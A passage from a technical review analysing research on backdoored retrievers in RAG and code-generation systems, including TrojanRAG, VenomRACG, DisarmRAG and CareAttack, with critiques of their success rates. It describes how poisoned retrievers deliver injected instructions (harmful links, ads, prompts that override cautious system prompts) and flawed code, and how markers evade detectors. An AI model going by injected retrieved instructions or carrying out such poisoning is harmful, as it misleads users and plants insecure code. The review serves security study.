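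The experiment with new triggers supports the same conclusion, since a retriever that reacts to a phrase it never saw in training may just be matching the question with passages about that question. Cheng and colleagues could have tested this by asking the targeted questions without a trigger, against the same poisoned collection. Their test on clean questions does not seem to check this, since it apparently uses a different and much larger set.

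An attack can fail at retrieval or at answering. If *r* is the share of triggered queries that retrieve an attacker passage, *g* the share of those that then produce the attacker's answer, and *b* the share that produce it without such a passage, the overall rate is

$$\text{answer success} = r\,g+(1-r)\,b$$

Some later studies report results for individual stages of the attack as well as the overall result. *UniC-RAG* (2025) reports a retrieval rate alongside its answer rate, and *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG* (2025) reports separate rates for retrieval, generation and the two together.

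Dai and colleagues rebuilt the TrojanRAG attack on Natural Questions, using rare tokens and stock phrases as triggers. With both kinds of trigger, the retriever had an F1 score of 100%, meaning it returned all of the attacker's passages and nothing else. Yet the language model gave the attacker's answer for only 41% of questions with tokens and 42% with stock phrases.

The likely reason is the system prompt. Dai and colleagues collected instructions that developers commonly give, such as checking the context for false information or using real-world knowledge. In one of their tests, which used another attack, the retriever found every attacker passage regardless of the prompt, but GPT-4o mini's rate of false answers fell from 87% to 33% when the prompt contained both instructions. The retest of TrojanRAG apparently used the same model with a cautious prompt, while the original used older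 models that were more likely to repeat retrieved text.

Dai and colleagues then trained TrojanRAG to retrieve a passage instructing the language model to trust the context. This raised the answer rate to 62% with token triggers and 65% with phrase triggers. When they trained it to retrieve both this passage and the false ones, it always retrieved the false passages but never the instruction. The false passages are about the question, so training only has to strengthen an existing match. The instruction is unrelated to the question's subject, so the trigger has to pull the query's vector away from that subject to reach it.

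Dai and colleagues also dispute that the backdoor is hard to notice. Their rebuilt TrojanRAG performed better on clean Natural Questions but much worse on HotpotQA and MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. However, they were promoting a rival attack, and ordinary fine-tuning on one dataset can also harm a retriever's performance on others. A fair test would compare TrojanRAG with a retriever trained the same way without the poison.

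### A topic tied to one document

Clop and Teglia (2024), in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, use the subject of the question as the trigger instead of special wording. The attacker gives the victim a collection containing one poisoned document and a dataset, which the victim uses to fine-tune the retriever. Most of the training pairs may be legitimate, but some match queries about the chosen topic with the poisoned document.

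This training changes only the query encoder, so the document's vector stays fixed. The query encoder learns to place every query on the topic close to that vector. This is probably easier to learn than the grammar trigger, because a good encoder already groups queries by subject and only has to move one group. The document the attacker wants retrieved is also in the training data, whereas Long and colleagues' retriever had to respond to passages it had never seen.

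The document contains an instruction to the language model instead of a false fact. Clop and Teglia tested instructions with three aims: making the model add a harmful link to its answer, advertise a food delivery service with a coupon code, or ignore the question and return a fixed message. They count an attack as successful if the link, the code or the message appears in the answer. This measure is less prone to false positives than looking for "China" or "2024", since a model is unlikely to produce a particular coupon code by chance.

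They first tested the language models without a retrieval attack, placing the document at each of ten positions among nine ordinary ones. The instruction generally worked best near the top of the list. Llama-3 followed it in up to 91% of cases and Vicuna in at most 27%. An attack that reliably ranks the document first therefore has an advantage over one that only gets it into the top ten.

Clop and Teglia tested retrieval using queries about Alzheimer's disease for the link and queries about nutrition for the advertisement. They searched NFCorpus, a medical collection of 3,633 documents, and HotpotQA's collection of more than five million. They compared the backdoor with corpus poisoning alone, in which a small set of passages about the topic, written by ChatGPT, carried the instruction. The table shows the share of queries on the topic that retrieved a poisoned document.

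| Topic and collection | Corpus poisoning, top 1 | Corpus poisoning, top 10 | Backdoor, top 1 | Backdoor, top 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alzheimer's, NFCorpus | 63% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Alzheimer's, HotpotQA | 17% | 78% | 99% | 99% |
| Nutrition, NFCorpus | 14% | 37% | 97% | 97% |
| Nutrition, HotpotQA | 6% | 33% | 98% | 100% |

Corpus poisoning works well when most queries share a keyword such as "Alzheimer", which the attacker can write into the passages. Queries about nutrition share no such word, and the embeddings of a few passages cannot be close to those of every question about food. The backdoor avoids this problem because it moves the query embeddings close to the document's embedding.

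The effect of this advantage on the final answer depends on the language model. With five or ten documents retrieved, the attack success rate on Llama-3 under corpus poisoning was identical to the retrieval rate for both topics in both collections. Llama-3 evidently followed the instruction almost every time the instruction was retrieved, so better retrieval led to more successful attacks. For nutrition queries on HotpotQA with five documents, the success rate was 25% with corpus poisoning and 100% with the backdoor.

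By contrast, Vicuna often left out the link, even though the backdoor always ranked the attacker's document first for Alzheimer's queries on NFCorpus. It inserted the link in 75% of answers with three retrieved documents, 35% with five and 17% with ten. Corpus poisoning achieved 19% with ten, so the backdoor gave the attacker no advantage in that setting. The extra harmless documents seem to have weakened the instruction's effect. Vicuna followed the instruction to insert the nutrition advertisement far more often, at 71 to 92% with the backdoor, perhaps because the advertisement suited the questions better.

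The comparison somewhat favours the backdoor because the corpus attack was mild. The survey by Xu and colleagues describes stronger corpus attacks, such as GASLITE, which uses the encoder's gradients to make passages rank highly for unseen queries about a concept. Clop and Teglia also do not report how many queries they tested on each topic or how many poisoned training pairs they used. Without the number of poisoned pairs, readers cannot judge how easily the victim would notice them in the dataset.

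Clop and Teglia concede that the backdoor is harder to carry out, since the victim must fine-tune on the attacker's data. *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (2026) objects to retriever backdoors in general because the access they require is often impractical. The objection is weaker against TrojanRAG, whose victim downloads a finished retriever, but that victim must also adopt the attacker's passages. Xu and colleagues later removed this requirement in *Backdoor in the Loop*.

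### Who sets off each trigger, and who could notice

Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Clop and Teglia measured how often their triggers occur in real queries. The frequencies in this table are therefore guesses based on how people usually write.

| Trigger | Who can set it off | How often it occurs naturally | What the logs would show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated rare token | The attacker, or a system that reads text the attacker wrote | Almost never | A strange string in the query |
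| Stock phrase | Any user who words a question that way | Perhaps often in chat, seldom in keyword search | Ordinary queries, but the same false answer again and again |
| Topic | Anyone who asks about it | As often as the topic comes up | Ordinary queries, but one document at the top for all of them |

A rare token gives the attacker the most control because users seldom type it by chance. "Mn" can stand for Minnesota and "cf" for cystic fibrosis, but hardly anyone types either three times in a row. However, the attacker has to supply the query, and Clop and Teglia argue that attackers gain little by making a system give them a bad answer. An exception is a system that automatically processes other people's text. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on film reviews, a token in a negative review made Vicuna label it positive 98.7% of the time. A studio could use this to distort a count of opinions,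 although anyone who read the review would see the token.

Innocent users can set off a stock-phrase trigger, and no single query looks suspicious. However, TrojanRAG also needs passages that suit the question, so the user has to both use the phrase and ask a question the attacker prepared for. If 2% of questions contained the phrase and one in a thousand was a prepared question, both would occur in about one in 50,000 questions. The attacker could prepare more questions, but users would soon complain about a system that answers "Jordan" to many different "who" questions. A real attacker would probably choose less conspicuous answers and would need to vary them.

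A topic is the most practical of these triggers because it lets the attacker target people by interest, such as showing a food advertisement to those who ask about food, without influencing how they word their questions. People also make grammar errors by accident, but they do so in questions on every subject, so the attacker's instruction would often be unrelated to the question, and Clop and Teglia suspect that such an instruction would work less well. Later attacks on search agents also use ordinary words as triggers.

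Counting how often each document is retrieved might reveal a topic backdoor, though inspecting the queries would not. A single document that ranks first for 97% or more of queries on a broad topic should stand out, at least if the topic is popular.

Clop and Teglia say a developer who monitors ordinary retrieval performance would miss the attack. On NFCorpus, the first result was relevant for 52% of benign queries after clean fine-tuning and for 51 or 52% with a backdoor. But these figures must exclude queries on the backdoored topic, for which the poisoned document ranks first. A developer's own test set may well include such queries, especially if the topic is as broad as nutrition. If a fifth of the test queries were about nutrition, the 52% would fall to about 42%. The developer would miss this drop only if the test pairs also came from the attacker and listed the poisoned document as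 the correct result.

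## Backdoored code search

Programmers often search for code by describing what it should do, and many now let a language model search and write the program for them. If the model's retriever has a backdoor, a common word in the request, such as "file", can make it return working functions that contain a security flaw. The attack can lead users to run insecure code without convincing them of anything false.

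### How a flaw gets from a search result into a program

A code retriever works much like DPR, but it searches functions instead of passages, with queries such as "return whether the given URI is valid". Training pairs are easy to collect because programmers usually write a short description with each function, which can serve as the query. CodeSearchNet, a widely used dataset, has about 2.3 million such pairs. In retrieval-augmented code generation, the top results go into a language model's prompt as examples.

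A flaw can be a very small part of a function. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) gives the example of a function that lets users download a log file by name. The safe version checks that the name doesn't lead outside the log folder. The flawed version only trims spaces, so a user who enters the right path can read other files on the server. The same description fits both versions, and a retriever trained to match descriptions with functions learns little that distinguishes them. *CoQuIR* (2025) compares 23 retrieval models and reports that even leading ones often fail to tell good implementations from flawed ones.

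Language models also stay close to the examples they are given. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four models write functions with one retrieved example each, then scored how closely the results resembled the correct function. A dense retriever ranked the correct function first for 79% of requests, and the models scored between 0.60 and 0.77 out of 1. BM25 ranked it first for only 14%, and the scores fell to between 0.16 and 0.24. Much of the generated code evidently came from the example.

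Lin and colleagues then added one flawed function, chosen to suit the request, to a collection of 12,053. A language model judged 42% of GPT-4o's programs insecure, up from 26%, and 48% of CodeLlama's, up from 29%. The resemblance scores hardly changed, so the programmer would probably still get the function they asked for.

### A word in the query and a name in the code

*Backdooring Neural Code Search* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced BadCode, an attack whose trigger combines an ordinary word in the query with a short string that the attacker adds to the name of a function or variable in the code. In the paper's example, the word is "URI" and the string is "sh". A real function that checks web addresses, with a flaw that lets an attacker crash the application, ranks thirteenth for the URI request above. It ranks first when "sh" is added to one of its names and the retriever is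 backdoored.

The query word sets off the attack, so it is clearer to call it the trigger and the string added to the code its marker. Sun and colleagues instead call the word the target and the string the trigger. The marker is harmless and only identifies the functions for the encoder to promote. With the grammar trigger, the encoder could match errors with errors, but here it has to learn a link between a word and a marker that are unrelated. The advantage for the attacker is that users type the trigger all the time.

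To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds the marker to training functions whose descriptions contain the trigger word. Each description stays with its correct function, so this is clean-label poisoning, and someone checking for mismatched pairs will find none. Sun and colleagues changed every pair that contained the word (about 5 to 12% of the training data) and left the training to the victim.

BadCode uses markers that often occur in functions described with the trigger word and seldom in functions described with other common words. Random strings have no connection with the trigger word, so the encoder learns little from them. Strings such as "name" and "get" are common in functions about files but also in many others. To compare the three kinds of marker, Sun and colleagues added each to a function from the middle of the results and recorded its new position. For the trigger word "file",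 BadCode's markers moved the function to an average of 21% of the way down the list, compared with 45% for random strings and 49% for common ones.

With the best marker for each of three trigger words, the function ranked on average 11% of the way down the results, which is still only place 2,200 in a list of 20,000 functions. It reached the top five for only 1.58% of queries.

In another test, the function started in eleventh place and reached the top five for 40.06% of queries and the top ten for 78.75%. An attacker could start from a similar rank by finding a flawed function that already suits the request. However, almost any small change might move a function from eleventh place to tenth, and Sun and colleagues give no results for an ordinary retriever on this test.

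BadCode had little effect on normal searches. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages one divided by the position of the correct function, fell from 0.928 to 0.923. The marked code was also fairly hard to spot. After a short introduction to backdoors in images or text, six computer science students searched sets of 100 functions, 25 of which were marked. They found 32 to 40% of BadCode's marked functions, and 38 to 55% of the functions they flagged were marked, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They found at least 92% of the functions altered using the earlier method in Wan and colleagues' *You See What I Want You to See* (2022), whose attack inserts logging code that never runs.

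### Making the encoder rely on the marker

A language model usually receives only the first few results, so BadCode would seldom affect the code it generates. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stronger attack, VenomRACG. The attacker publishes a backdoored retriever checkpoint and posts a few flawed functions on public sites that developers use to build their collections.

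VenomRACG places the marker in the training functions differently from BadCode. BadCode appends it to an existing name, preferably a variable that appears only a few times, so the function keeps nearly all its meaning. The encoder can then match the function with its description without relying much on the marker. VenomRACG instead replaces a whole name with the marker, choosing the name whose removal moves the function's vector the furthest.

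The contrastive loss may explain why this works. Suppose meaning alone gives the correct function 98% of the total in the formula. The loss is then 0.02, and learning the marker can hardly reduce it. If the missing name cuts that share to 60%, the loss rises to 0.51. Learning the marker is then an easy way to reduce the loss, because the marker appears in the functions that go with "file" and in very few others. Meaning becomes a poorer guide, but the rest of the function is unchanged, so Li and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they describe it as a match that ordinary meaning cannot explain.

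Placement made a large difference. For "file", ASR@5 was 50.04% when the marker replaced the most disruptive name and 16.49% when it replaced the least disruptive one.

VenomRACG also chooses its markers differently. Li and colleagues looked for strings that are rare in ordinary code but common in a collection of functions with known flaws. A marker that is rare in ordinary code seldom promotes a function by accident. Since it is also common in flawed code, it won't look out of place in the attacker's functions, at least to software that checks for unusual strings. The detector KillBadCode flagged none of the markers.

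Li and colleagues reversed the placement rule for the functions they planted in the collection, favouring names whose replacement barely changed the function's vector. The encoder had already learned the marker by then, so the priority was to keep the code looking natural.

A human reviewer might well notice a variable named with one of the candidate markers, which include "backdoor" and "ulner", probably a fragment of "vulnerable". BadCode had passed a test with human readers, but Li and colleagues didn't repeat it.

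### Ten functions among 22,000

Li and colleagues trained the retriever on 412,178 Python pairs from CodeSearchNet and searched the 22,176 functions in its test set. They planted ten flawed functions from real projects, about 0.05% of the collection. The trigger words were "given", "file" and "get", each of which appeared in 6 to 8% of the queries. The attack success rates cover only queries with the trigger word.

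Every test has two versions. In one, the attacker knows the collection and uses it to choose which flawed functions to plant. In the other, the attacker chooses them using other public code. The last two columns show how much of the code that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote from the top ten results was judged insecure.

| Trigger word | Collection known to attacker? | BadCode ASR@5 | VenomRACG ASR@5 | VenomRACG ASR@10 | Insecure code, GPT-4o | Insecure code, DeepSeek |
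| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| given | yes | 0.23% | 36.64% | 51.23% | 35.98% | 36.27% |
| file | yes | 2.30% | 50.04% | 63.70% | 39.27% | 42.21% |
| get | yes | 0.35% | 38.58% | 51.18% | 33.91% | 32.35% |
| given | no | 0.23% | 51.29% | 66.06% | 41.44% | 38.71% |
| file | no | 1.22% | 39.41% | 55.82% | 29.51% | 24.41% |
| get | no | 0.43% | 42.13% | 53.54% | 29.49% | 32.87% |

The paper's introduction gives the top-5 rate as 51.29% in one place and about 40% in another. The 51.29% is the highest of the six results and is for "given" with an unknown collection. Li and colleagues attribute it to the known collection, but the rate there was 36.64%. They don't say which setting the 40% refers to. The closest result is 39.41%, for "file" with an unknown collection, and the average of all six is 43%.

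If the ten planted functions were ranked at random, at least one would appear in the top five for 0.23% of queries. BadCode's rate for "given" is therefore no better than chance, while VenomRACG's rates are more than 160 times chance. Li and colleagues don't report how often an ordinary retriever returns the planted functions, but BadCode's failure suggests that such functions rarely rank highly by themselves.

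Planting more functions also made the attack more effective. With "file" and a known collection, one planted function reached the top five for 12.22% of queries, and planting a hundred raised the rate to 82.65%.

Knowing the collection gave no clear advantage, since the attack did better without that knowledge for two of the three words. To choose its ten functions, VenomRACG divides the available code into ten groups and takes the flawed function closest to the centre of each. With "file" and a known collection, this gave an ASR@5 of 50.04%, compared with 38.50% for ten flawed functions picked at random. Careful selection seems to help, but most of the effect comes from the encoder. Li and colleagues do not report how much results varied across repeated runs, and with so few planted functions, chance could explain gaps of about ten points.

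The test with an unknown collection is also easier than it sounds. The collection comes from CodeSearchNet, like the training pairs, so the attacker's encoder is well suited to it. A company's private code would be a harder test. The queries are also descriptions from CodeSearchNet. "Given" is common in such descriptions ("given a list, return its largest element"), but people may use it less when they ask for code.

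On clean queries, the backdoored retrievers had an MRR of 0.657 to 0.669, against 0.614 for the ordinary retriever. Li and colleagues suggest that the backdoor helps the encoder separate queries with the trigger word from the rest. But five of the six retrievers with backdoors from the two older attacks also beat the ordinary one, so the comparison may be flawed. The backdoored retrievers' scores leave out queries with the trigger word, and the ordinary retriever's score may include them.

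It is unknown how well a backdoored retriever finds the correct function when the query contains the trigger word. An operator might not notice a problem with these queries, because if MRR fell by half for queries with "file", the overall score would drop by only about 3%.

### How much of the generated code is insecure

Li and colleagues say more than 40% of the generated code was vulnerable in targeted cases, but only two of the twelve results in the table are above 40%, and the average is 35%. Some of that code would have been vulnerable without the attack. The average was 22% with BadCode, whose functions almost never reached the language model, so VenomRACG seems to add about 13 points.

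Those rates come from a language model acting as judge, and it made many mistakes. Li and colleagues compared it with two human reviewers on 100 programs. The judge caught 71.2% of the insecure programs and correctly passed 77.1% of the secure ones. If *p* is the true share of insecure programs, the judge reports

$$0.712\,p+0.229\,(1-p)$$

Even if every program were secure, the judge would label 22.9% of them insecure, so most of the roughly 22% reported with BadCode could be false alarms. The judge's errors also make VenomRACG look weaker than it is, because each extra percentage point of insecure code raises the reported rate by only 0.483 points. If the judge was equally accurate in every test, VenomRACG adds about 27 points rather than the reported 13.

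The check may also have used an unrepresentative sample. The percentages imply that the human reviewers found 52 insecure programs among the 100 and the judge found 48. But GPT-4o generated these programs in the "file" test with an unknown collection, where the judge's overall rate was 29.51%. A random sample of 100 would almost never differ that much from the overall rate. Perhaps the sample came only from queries that had retrieved a planted function. In any case, the direction of the attack's effect is much better established than its size.

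An attacker who can predict the requests doesn't need a backdoor. Gadey and colleagues wrote one flawed function for each of 85 expected requests and added them to a collection searched by an ordinary retriever. All 85 appeared in the top three results for their requests, even when the requests were reworded. Of the programs that language models then generated, 80 to 93% had the intended flaw, depending on the model. Code Llama produced the flaw in 79 of 85 cases with the flawed functions and in 25 with sound ones.

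But each function that Gadey and colleagues planted serves a narrow purpose. On 50 programming tasks they hadn't prepared for, a planted function reached the top three results only eight times. By contrast, VenomRACG's ten functions can appear for any request that contains the trigger word.

The drawback is that many of the planted functions won't suit the request. "File" hints at the subject, but "given" and "get" could appear in a request for almost anything. A planted function was in the top ten for 57% of VenomRACG's targeted queries on average. A 27-point increase in insecure code therefore means that only about half of those retrievals led to insecure code. Poor fit is a likely reason. In tests by Lin and colleagues, 28% of programs were insecure when the retrieved example had little in common with the request, and 53% when it was very close. That gap overstates the effect of fit, because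 the close examples were also more often flawed themselves.

### What carries over to prose

The two-part trigger is not specific to code. An attacker could train a retriever to link a common query word with an unusual phrase in a passage, and users would set off the attack without making a grammar mistake. Weakening the normal match between query and passage should also work in prose, since the contrastive loss is the same. Long and colleagues' finding that hard negatives strengthened the grammar backdoor is consistent with this, because hard negatives also make subject matter a less reliable guide to relevance. But Li and colleagues tested only Python code and one type of encoder.

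The marker would be harder to hide in prose than in code. An attacker can rename a variable without changing how the program runs, but replacing a word in a sentence usually changes the meaning or reads oddly. The nearest equivalents to variable names in prose are invented names, reference numbers and unusual synonyms. One replacement may also change a passage's vector less, because a passage of 100 words tends to repeat its subject in several ways, while a short function may depend on one or two informative names.

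VenomRACG relies on large collections of real functions with known flaws, often paired with corrected versions, to choose its markers. Unlike flawed code, false statements have no characteristic vocabulary. Spam might have one, so the method could suit an attacker who wants to promote advertisements better than one who wants to change a fact.

The biggest difference is in the harm. A false passage contradicts correct passages or what the language model learned in training, so a cautious prompt can reduce its effect, as probably happened in the retest of TrojanRAG. A flawed function can answer the request correctly, without contradicting anything, and still be dangerous, so it will pass a test that checks only whether the program works. Security scanners exist for code and have no real counterpart for prose, but Bandit, a common scanner for Python, detected only 21.2% of the programs that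 the human reviewers in the study by Li and colleagues found insecure.

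## Backdoors written into the weights by model editing

The backdoors described so far come from training a retriever on poisoned pairs. Model editing instead changes a small part of an already trained network so that chosen inputs give new outputs, while the outputs for other inputs stay almost the same. DisarmRAG, introduced by Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) in *Disabling Self-Correction in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Stealthy Retriever Poisoning*, edits a retriever to return a passage of instructions for chosen questions. A later attack, CareAttack, edits a retriever to rank false passages higher for a hundred chosen questions at once.

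### How an edit works

Researchers developed model editing to correct facts in language models without retraining them. ROME, an early method, treats a weight matrix as a store of keys and values, as *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) explains. The key is the vector that enters the matrix when the model reads about a subject, and the value is the vector that comes out. ROME changes the matrix so that one key produces a new value, while the outputs for other keys change as little as possible. Its successor, MEMIT, edits many facts at once.

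The simplest edit of this kind adds a matrix made from the key *k* and the desired change in output *r*.

$$\Delta W=\frac{r\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

The output for *k* then changes by exactly *r*. The output for another input *x* changes by *r* times the overlap (*k*·*x*)/(*k*·*k*). An input with an overlap of 0.9 receives 90% of the change, and one with an overlap of 0.05 receives 5%. An edit therefore barely affects unrelated queries, but may affect similar ones almost as much as the target.

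MEND edits a model from a single example by transforming the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use, as *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) describes. DisarmRAG follows this approach and trains a second network, the editor, to transform the gradient. CareAttack builds on MEMIT.

Model edits affect only the questions the attacker lists, whereas retraining can teach an encoder to react to a feature, such as a grammar error, in queries the attacker has never seen. However, edits do less damage to retrieval for other queries. When Dai and colleagues trained a retriever directly to match victim queries with an instruction, the share of relevant passages in its top 100 results (top-100 recall) fell from 70.6% to 50.1% on HotpotQA. An edit for one query lowered recall by 0.4 points.

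The saving in computing time is less clear. A trained editor takes about 2.5 seconds per edit, but training it took 338 seconds for one victim query and 4.4 hours for 25. For the 25 queries, that is about 630 seconds each, close to the average of 679 seconds for the retraining methods. Editing saves much computing time only if the attacker can reuse the editor for new targets.

### Language models that reject false passages

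DisarmRAG is motivated by the problem seen in the retest of TrojanRAG, that a language model with a cautious prompt often rejects false passages. Dai and colleagues measured this by testing PoisonedRAG on five models. The retriever always found the false passages. They count an attack as successful only if the response contains the attacker's answer and omits the correct one. These are the success rates on Natural Questions under three system prompts.

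| Language model | Asked for a short answer | No extra instruction | Asked to check the passages and use its own knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 78% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 52% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74% | 56% | 18% |
| Qwen-Max | 82% | 66% | 19% |
| QwQ | 87% | 55% | 19% |

The average fell from 82% with the short-answer prompt to 23% with the cautious one. The request to check the passages and use outside knowledge seems to matter more than answer length, because also asking for brevity in the cautious prompt raised the average only to 28%.

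The definition of success explains part of the pattern. A long response has more room to mention both answers, and a response that mentions both counts as a failed attack even if it leaves the reader unsure which is right. A refusal also counts as a failed attack, so a success rate of 19% doesn't mean the model answered the other 81% of the questions correctly.

The tests also suit models that can check a passage against what they know. Natural Questions covers public facts that a large model has probably seen in training. A model could hardly reject a false passage about a company's internal travel policy unless another passage contradicted it.

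### How DisarmRAG confines the change

For each victim query, the DisarmRAG attacker adds several false passages to the collection, along with a passage of instructions to the language model. The instructions are meant to override the developer's cautious prompt and make the model rely on the retrieved text, even when the model could answer correctly without that text. The attacker can't see the developer's prompt, so Dai and colleagues tested attacking instructions against simulated defensive prompts. Over three rounds, they varied both and kept the most successful of each.

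An ordinary retriever is unlikely to return instructions unrelated to the question. The corpus attack GASLITE can force them into the results by appending a string of tokens, but the resulting text had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text) of 2,818, compared with 35 for normal text. DisarmRAG instead edits the encoder to retrieve the instructions, so they can stay in plain English, with a perplexity of 36.

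The editor learns from 100 examples. Each contains a victim query, the attacker's instructions, a second query and some harmless instructions. A contrastive loss pulls the victim query and the attacker's instructions together. It also pushes the victim query away from the harmless instructions, and the attacker's instructions away from the second query. Another term keeps both queries where they were:

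$$L_{\text{reg}}=\left(1-q_v^{\text{orig}}\cdot q_v^{\text{edit}}\right)+\left(1-q_n^{\text{orig}}\cdot q_n^{\text{edit}}\right)$$

Here *q_v* and *q_n* are the vectors of the victim query and the second query, each taken before and after the edit. If the vectors have length 1, each bracket is zero when the edit leaves that query's vector unchanged and grows as the vector moves. The vector for the attacker's instructions isn't constrained this way, so training should close the gap mostly by moving it towards the query's vector.

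Keeping the query in place also helps the attacker retrieve the false passages, which are about the query's subject. DisarmRAG usually returns the instructions and four false passages together, which the rebuilt TrojanRAG failed to do.

The constraint on the query matters more than the use of an editor. When Dai and colleagues kept the editor but removed the constraint, top-100 recall on Natural Questions fell by 67 points to about 10%, too low for anyone to adopt the retriever.

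Less is known about the protection for similar queries. Dai and colleagues describe the second query as close in meaning to the victim query, but their example pairs a question about a television series with one about photosynthesis. Training on such pairs would protect unrelated questions much better than questions about another season of the same series.

### DisarmRAG on six language models

Dai and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of three sets, using the strongest defensive prompt from their simulated contest. The table gives the success rates under the same strict definition, with Contriever as the retriever. The second column shows the best result among three corpus attacks that used false passages without the instructions.

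| Language model | Best corpus attack, Natural Questions | DisarmRAG, Natural Questions | DisarmRAG, HotpotQA | DisarmRAG, MS MARCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26% | 82% | 81% | 76% |
| Qwen-Max | 32% | 80% | 89% | 73% |
| QwQ | 31% | 93% | 85% | 82% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22% | 91% | 82% | 69% |

The paper's abstract reports success rates above 90%, but only four of the 18 DisarmRAG results in the table are that high, all on Natural Questions, and the average is 84%. With a second version of Contriever, two of 18 exceeded 90%. The attack is still far stronger than the corpus attacks, and it remained effective when the defensive prompt changed. Success rates on the four models tested were still 85 to 91% with a prompt that told the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, together with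 two other precautions.

Much of the improvement comes from the instructions rather than the edit. When GASLITE forced the instructions into an unedited retriever's results, GPT-4o mini gave the attacker's answer to 83% of Natural Questions, compared with 48% for false passages alone and 94% for DisarmRAG. The edit's main advantage is that it delivers the instructions without GASLITE's suspicious string, which is also why DisarmRAG still worked against the anomaly filter that Dai and colleagues tried.

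The results in the table also use a separate edited retriever for each question. A real attacker would publish one checkpoint and probably want it to cover more than one question. When one retriever was edited for 25 victim queries, the success rate on GPT-4o mini was 78% for both Natural Questions and HotpotQA and 83% for MS MARCO.

A single edit does little harm to ordinary retrieval. Top-100 recall fell by 1.1 points on Natural Questions and 0.1 on MS MARCO. Dai and colleagues say the differences stay within 1% across a benchmark of 13 datasets, but their full results include a drop in mean reciprocal rank from 66.0% to 64.0% on FEVER, a fact-checking set. With 25 victim queries, top-100 recall fell by 3 to 4 points on the three question sets, and mean reciprocal rank on HotpotQA fell by 5 points. GTE, a different retriever, lost 3.5 points of recall on Natural Questions after an edit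 for one query.

These measures do not capture how often the instructions appear in the results for other people's questions. One stray passage among 100 results hardly affects top-100 recall, and Dai and colleagues report no separate count. A developer who saw the same instructions in the results for several unrelated questions would have a clear sign of an attack.

### Editing for many questions at once

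*Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, by Liu and colleagues (2026), addresses what happens when one edit must work for many questions. Their attack, CareAttack, uses five false passages for each question and is meant to fill the top five results with them. It adds no instructions to the language model.

Two questions conflict if they have similar keys but need different changes. In the extreme case, both have the key *k*, but one needs the change *r* and the other needs −*r*, so an edit that weights them equally does nothing. When the keys are only similar, the edit is a compromise that may be too weak for either question.

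CareAttack looks for such pairs and puts the questions in separate groups, then calculates an update for each group. The updates can still cancel when added together. If the update for one group points partly against the update for another, CareAttack removes the opposing part:

$$\Delta_g \leftarrow \Delta_g-\frac{\Delta_g\cdot\Delta_h}{\lVert\Delta_h\rVert^2}\,\Delta_h \qquad \text{if } \Delta_g\cdot\Delta_h<0$$

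For example, if the updates are (2, −1) and (0, 1), the first becomes (2, 0) and no longer opposes the second. DisarmRAG applies the same operation to gradients when it trains an editor for several queries. The operation can't resolve a conflict between two questions with identical keys, because a matrix gives only one output for each input.

A repair stage then trains the edited weights a little further, using other questions to restore their original rankings and the target questions to keep the false passages on top. The attacker can collect the original rankings by running the unedited retriever and doesn't need its training data.

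Liu and colleagues tested two recent open retrievers on collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. They used 100 target questions from each of three question sets. This table gives the average number of false passages in the top five results. In this comparison, PoisonedRAG adds optimised text to the passages, while MEMIT makes one edit for all the questions without checking for conflicts.

| Retriever and question set | Unedited | PoisonedRAG | MEMIT | CareAttack |
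| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Embedding, Natural Questions | 2.65 | 4.53 | 4.90 | 4.93 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, MS MARCO | 1.87 | 4.29 | 4.86 | 4.84 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, HotpotQA | 4.72 | 4.97 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| BGE-M3, Natural Questions | 3.18 | 4.84 | 4.87 | 4.90 |
| BGE-M3, MS MARCO | 2.41 | 4.68 | 4.80 | 4.89 |
| BGE-M3, HotpotQA | 4.87 | 5.00 | 4.99 | 4.99 |

Editing clearly works, but handling conflicts adds little. CareAttack beats MEMIT by at most 0.09 passages and does slightly worse in one case. The hundred questions are unrelated, so they may contain few serious conflicts. A batch of similar questions with different false answers would be a better test.

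The repair stage made more difference, at least for Qwen3-Embedding. Liu and colleagues measured side effects as the change in the average number of correct passages in the top five for other questions. For Qwen3-Embedding on Natural Questions, this change was 0.082 with MEMIT and 0.002 with CareAttack. But with BGE-M3, MEMIT had smaller side effects than CareAttack on both Natural Questions and MS MARCO. The measure may also hide damage, because a gain on one question cancels a loss on another.

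Liu and colleagues also compared the edited retriever with an unedited one searching the same poisoned collection, a control that Cheng and colleagues left out of their TrojanRAG tests. On MS MARCO, the false passages alone led Mistral-7B to give the attacker's answer to 47% of questions, and the edit raised this to 93%. On HotpotQA, the edit raised the rate only from 94% to 96%. The edit helps the attacker more when the original retriever ranks the false passages lower.

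These rates count any response that contains the attacker's answer, even if it also gives the correct one. The language models tested, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-7B, are small and old, and they rarely rejected the passages. A cautious prompt on a stronger model would probably reduce CareAttack's success, as it did for PoisonedRAG, because filling the top five results with false passages doesn't stop a model from using what it learned in training.

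CareAttack edits 1.58% of the retriever's weights, all in one type of matrix. The edit survived further training on harmless data. On MS MARCO, the average number of false passages fell from 4.84 to 4.29, so the attack kept 81.5% of its gain. But this was a mild test, because the later training adapted two other types of matrix. Training that updated the edited weights might remove more of the backdoor.

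### A whole question as the trigger

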